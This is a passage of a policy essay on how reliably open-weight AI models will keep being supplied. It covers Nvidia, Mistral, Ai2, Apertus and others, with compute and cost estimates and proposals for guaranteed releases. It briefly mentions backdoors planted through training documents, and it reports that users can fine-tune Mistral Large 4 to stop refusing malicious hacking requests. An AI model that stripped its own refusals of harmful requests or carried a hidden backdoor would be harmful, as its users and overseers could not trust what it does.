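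The money should soon produce results. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced a new family of models, Nemotron 4, and it plans to release the first, Super, early in 2027. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026), the company wants the family to compete with the best open models in the world. Nvidia also claims that Super will produce text up to five times as fast as comparable models, but, as Infobae's *Nvidia lanzará en 2027 Nemotron 4, una IA de código abierto* (2026) points out, nobody outside the company can test that yet.

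Nvidia wants more companies to run their own models partly because it now depends on a few huge customers, such as OpenAI and Microsoft, that are designing their own chips. That motive should last, but Nvidia's Nemotron models compete with those customers' models, and the customers could press the company to hold back releases. The US government has even more influence over Nvidia. Jensen Huang's brief absence in November made supporters of open models doubt the company's commitment. Infobae, citing Reuters, reported that the White House helped him return because it considered him an advocate of such models. A different administration might want someone else to run the company.

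Mistral's Large 4 is the strongest model from outside China and the United States. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, according to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*, and Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, gives the time as roughly two months. The company has not published the training compute, but the chips allow an estimate. Nvidia's B200, a chip of the same generation, can do about 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. If the chips ran for 60 days at 40% of that rate, they did

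3,800 × 0.4 × (2,250 × 10^12) × (60 × 86,400) ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

nearly as much as the largest known Chinese runs. At 20% of the peak it would be half that. Mistral therefore seems to have enough computing to compete with the Chinese leaders, and its lower scores probably have more to do with data and post-training.

Large 4 does better in computer security than overall. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that the preview version scored 50 on Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index, compared with 33 for GPT-6 Astra and 29 for Claude Opus 5.5. The closed models scored badly because they declined some of the tasks. On one test, which involves reproducing and fixing real software flaws, Large 4 scored 82% and Astra scored zero. Astra was clearly better on the other two tests, so it remains the more capable model, but a company under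 attack may prefer Large 4 because it is less likely to refuse to help.

Investors pay for most of this work. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 in a round led by Samsung, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The French armed forces ministry also signed an agreement with the company in January, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. Pierre Stock, a vice-president at Mistral, told the same site that nobody could ever cut off access to the model, because copies of the weights would be all over the internet. That is true of Large 4, but its successor will need more chips, which come from an American company subject to US export rules. France and the EU could also stop a release, and officials had a chance to object in October, when Mistral let state authorities test the model for three weeks before publishing the weights.

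Other developers couldn't rebuild Large 4. The European Open Source AI Index (2026), which checks what developers publish, found no training code or paper for the previous model, Large 3. Mistral had not yet published a detailed technical report on Large 4 when it released the weights, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). The licence also requires anyone who sells access to the model to make a separate agreement with Mistral.

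In November, the best open model from an American start-up was Inkling 2 Small, made by Thinking Machines. Sequoia Capital writes that the company did the first training run of the original Inkling independently and used Kimi's outputs only to begin post-training. If China stopped releases, Thinking Machines could keep using the old Kimi weights as a teacher, but it would not get a better Kimi. Investors in Thinking Machines and in Reflection, which makes Beam, are betting on unproven businesses. Amazon, whose Ergo was the best American open model in December, can afford as many successors as it likes. All three companies are subject to orders from the American government.

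OpenAI and Google have the chips and researchers to do more than any of these companies, but they keep their best models closed. Both have released open models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, but neither publishes all the data and code needed to retrain them from scratch.

### How much the other suppliers depend on Nvidia

These suppliers are not entirely separate. In March 2026 Nvidia launched the Nemotron Coalition, whose members include Mistral, Thinking Machines and Reflection. Members contribute training data, tests and design ideas to Nemotron 4 while still building their own models. The training start-up Prime Intellect gave the project 300,000 simulated environments, in which a model can practise tasks and receive a score.

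The coalition improves Nemotron 4, but it also makes several suppliers of open models depend on Nvidia's goodwill. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all of them and is buying Hugging Face, where they publish their weights. It has little reason to harm them, but others could harm them all through it. An American order that stopped Nvidia from supplying a country's data centres would harm both commercial and public developers there.

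### Suppliers that publish data and code

A few organisations publish nearly everything they use to train a model. The best known is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit that makes the Olmo models. According to Jon Peddie Research, Ai2 is receiving $75 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and $77 million from Nvidia over five years. The NSF money comes from a programme for shared research facilities. Part of Nvidia's contribution is hardware, which another company will run for Ai2.

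The grant comes to about $30 million a year. If Ai2 spent all of that on renting chips at $3 an hour, it would get about 10 million chip-hours, or around 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP on H100s running at 40% of their peak. That is less than one of the largest Chinese training runs, and it would leave nothing for staff or experiments. Ai2 can train good small models on this budget, but it could not replace Moonshot. The US government could also end its part of the funding without forbidding anything.

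Switzerland's Apertus is a public project of two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre. They trained the first version, released in September 2025, on the centre's public supercomputer. Only Swiss authorities can directly order them to stop, and they have no investors expecting a profit. However, the model was never close to the frontier, and many other sciences also use the supercomputer.

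The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi makes the K2 line, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. It released K2-V2, a model with 70 billion weights, in December 2025 with a full account of its training data and method. The newer K2 Horizon scored less than half as many points as Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The institute belongs to a university that the emirate's government founded and funds. That government is rich, but it could tell the institute to stop releasing models. The institute also needs American export licences for its chips.

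### What full publication adds

Anyone who has a model's training data and method, as well as its weights, can retrain it differently. Lin and colleagues propose a strict test of whether a developer has published enough to make this possible. They call a model "fully open and sovereign" only if everything that went into it is public and none of it is proprietary. They accept widely available collections of web text as starting points, since nobody could trace every page back to its author.

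Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) shows how far a large commercial model can meet this test. It comes with the base model, training data, practice environments and method. Nvidia also published experiments that others no longer need to repeat. In one, adding Nvidia's legal texts raised a smaller model's average score on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7. Nvidia reports, too, that training became unstable at one point and that more precise arithmetic didn't fix it.

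Nemotron still fails the strict test. In the model card, Nvidia promises only "major portions" of the text used in the first training run. Alibaba's Qwen models also wrote or sorted some of the data, including summaries of 5.4 million court cases, and Alibaba hasn't published Qwen's training data. The reliance on Qwen matters less for continued supply, because anyone who repeats the training can use the finished summaries without running Qwen. It matters more to someone who fears the Chinese state, since a bias in Qwen could have passed into the summaries.

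The cost of repeating a training run is modest by the standards of the industry. At six operations per active weight per token, the first run of Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 55 billion active weights and 20 trillion tokens, used

6 × (55 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The table shows the same calculation for two other models and the cost of renting H100 chips at $3 an hour, again assuming the chips run at 40% of their peak.

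| Model | Active weights | Training text | FLOP | Chip rental for one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 20 trillion tokens | 6.6 × 10^24 | $14 million |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | $13 million |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 6 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^24 | $2.4 million |

A medium-sized country or a large company could easily pay any of these sums. The table excludes the costs of post-training, staff and failed attempts. It also excludes most of the original developer's experiments, but these needn't be repeated because the published method already incorporates their results. If Nvidia stopped releasing Nemotron openly, another organisation could retrain the old model with newer text, more languages or a different design, and leave out any documents it distrusted. Retraining without those documents would remove any backdoor they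 had caused, as well as any that Nvidia had added at the end of training. Fine-tuning the finished weights can't guarantee that.

Others can therefore keep producing open models after a developer stops releasing them, but only if someone pays for the work. Repeating a training run from June 2026 produces a model at roughly the level of June 2026, and keeping up with the frontier takes new experiments and larger runs every year. Full publication gives a successor a much better starting point than weights alone and saves it perhaps a year or two of work, but the successor still needs chips and researchers.

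### More American developers and public funding

Several people have proposed ways to make the supply of open models more reliable. The ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), which began in August 2025 with a text by Nathan Lambert, recommends that the United States maintain several laboratories devoted to open models, each with at least 10,000 leading chips. In Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, Lambert calls the project a community movement and says he isn't raising money or starting an organisation.

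Ten thousand chips is about the right number. Running at 40% of their peak, 10,000 H100s would take about two months to match the largest Chinese training runs, and newer chips would be faster. Lambert's estimate of at least $100 million for access to 10,000 chips, reported by Slashdot, looks too low. At $3 per chip per hour, $100 million would rent them for only 139 days, and a full year would cost about $260 million. Together, several laboratories would need around a billion dollars a year, excluding salaries.

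Companies have since done some of what the project asked for. Nvidia and Amazon can each afford such a laboratory, and Ergo is about as good as most of the leading Chinese open models. But developers had not moved back to American models by early 2026. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models and is the source of Sequoia's figure for Qwen's large share of new adaptations. More American laboratories would protect users well if China ordered its laboratories to stop releasing open models, but would not help if the United States gave its own laboratories the same order.

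Public funding from several countries could deal with that problem. Ten governments that each paid $100 million a year would provide $1 billion, which is 33 times Ai2's annual grant but a seventh of the cloud bill reported for Nvidia. If one government left, the project would lose a tenth of its budget. The members would have to spread the computers over several countries and agree that no single government could veto a release. They would also need to publish the data and method, so that the other members could carry on if the country with the largest computer seized it.

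No public project on this scale exists for open models. Building one would be hard because governments take years to agree on shared facilities, while a model can lose its lead within months. Governments would also have to compete for researchers with companies that pay far more. It would be cheaper to fund several national projects that share data and code and combine their computing only for an occasional large training run. Switzerland's project and Ai2's could already share data and code.

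### Licensed access to closed models

An American developer may legally train on the outputs of a Chinese open model, but the terms of GPT and Claude forbid training a competing model on their outputs. Sequoia therefore suggests that closed developers sell training rights to verified companies in Western and allied countries, including companies that publish their weights. Buyers would get access some time after a model's launch, and only to agreed abilities, excluding the most sensitive biological and hacking skills. The seller would measure and audit how buyers used this access. If closed developers didn't offer such licences voluntarily, the government could make them a condition of large federal contracts.

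This would probably improve American and European open models at moderate cost, and their developers could stop relying on Chinese models as teachers. If access came six months after a closed model's launch, and the buyer needed another three months to train and publish its own model, the new open model would be about nine months behind in whatever it learned. That is a longer lag than Moonshot's in November 2026, but much better than having no new open models.

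The proposal offers weak protection against a dominant closed developer. The seller would set the price and the delay, and could end the licence when a customer became a serious rival. A government that enforced the licences through its contracts could also decide who got them. Excluding hacking skills is sensible, but it would also leave out knowledge that a company like Hugging Face needs to defend itself against attacks. Licensed access makes most sense as an extra source of training data for developers that could manage without it.

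### Binding promises to publish older flagships

A developer could also commit to publishing each flagship after a fixed delay. If it launches a new flagship every T months and publishes each one D months after launch, its newest open model is always between D and D + T months old. With T = 4 and D = 12, that is between 12 and 16 months.

Models that old are a poor substitute for the best open models of late 2026, so such a promise would add little while other developers kept releasing good ones. But if all other releases stopped, the promised models would keep the lag from growing past 16 months, as long as the developer stayed at the frontier and kept its word.

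Short-term promises to release weights have had mixed results. Mistral said it would publish Large 4 by the end of October and did so on the 29th, while Meta was late with Muse Spark's weights. A promise that has to hold for years needs to be more binding than a blog post. It could be part of a contract with large customers or a condition of public funding, and the developer could deposit the weights with a trustee in another country. The contract would also have to cover models that the developer uses only internally. Otherwise the developer could avoid releasing its best model's weights by never launching the model.

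### When a promised model turns out to be dangerous

A guarantee of release takes away the developer's last chance to withhold a dangerous model. Suppose a company has promised to publish its flagship model after a year, then discovers that the model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. If the promise is absolute, the company has to publish a model it knows could lead to a great many deaths. Anyone who thinks open weights give dangerous capabilities to people who will misuse them will see this as a decisive objection to guaranteed releases. Joint public funding with no national veto has the same problem.

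One answer is that the delay itself reduces the danger, because during the year the developer can see what customers try to do with the closed version, and defenders can use it to find and repair weak software before attackers have the weights. Mistral used its three weeks of testing partly for this. The company admits that Large 4 could make real attacks easier, and reports that the released version refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, though users can train it to stop refusing. A year is a reasonable time to repair important software, but far too short to develop and distribute vaccines against diseases that nobody has made yet.

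Biology therefore needs a threshold too. The contract could specify in advance which test results would suspend a release, for example if the model gave amateurs substantial help with a dangerous step. It is difficult to choose who should judge the results, because a developer that wants to sell access and a government that fears open models both have a strong incentive to find the model dangerous. Independent testers from several countries would be harder to pressure. They could publish their reasons and retest the model every six months, and in the meantime the developer could release a version trained without the dangerous material.

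Thresholds make guaranteed release defensible, but the guarantee then weakens as models improve. The abilities most likely to suspend a release, especially hacking, are also those that would make an open model useful against a powerful opponent. A guarantee with sensible thresholds can secure the supply of models for research, business and journalism fairly well, but it can't ensure that people facing an opponent with the best closed model will always have an open model close to it in ability.

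### Which suppliers would still release

The table covers each way of stopping separately, and its entries are judgements about who would keep releasing open models. "Slower" means the supplier would probably still publish models, but later or weaker ones. The chip column assumes that the United States withholds advanced chips from all foreign developers, which goes well beyond its rules in December 2026. The last column assumes a ban on all open models inside the United States, whereas proposals so far concern Chinese ones.

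No single event would stop every supplier. But if the Chinese and US governments both banned open releases, only Mistral, Apertus and the Institute of Foundation Models would still be free to make them. All three make weaker models and buy American chips.

| Supplier | Selling access pays better | China forbids releases | US forbids releases | Closed developers block distillation | US withholds chips abroad | US bans using or hosting open models |
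|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers | Few | No | Yes | Slower | Slower | Yes, for users elsewhere |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Amazon | Probably | Yes | No | Probably | Yes | Unlikely |
| Thinking Machines, Reflection | Unlikely | Yes | No | Probably | Yes | Unlikely |
| OpenAI, Google | Weaker models only | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Mistral | Uncertain | Yes | Yes | Probably | Slower | Yes, for users elsewhere |
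| Ai2 | Yes, while grants last | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Apertus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slower | Yes, for users elsewhere |
| Institute of Foundation Models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Slower | Yes, for users elsewhere |
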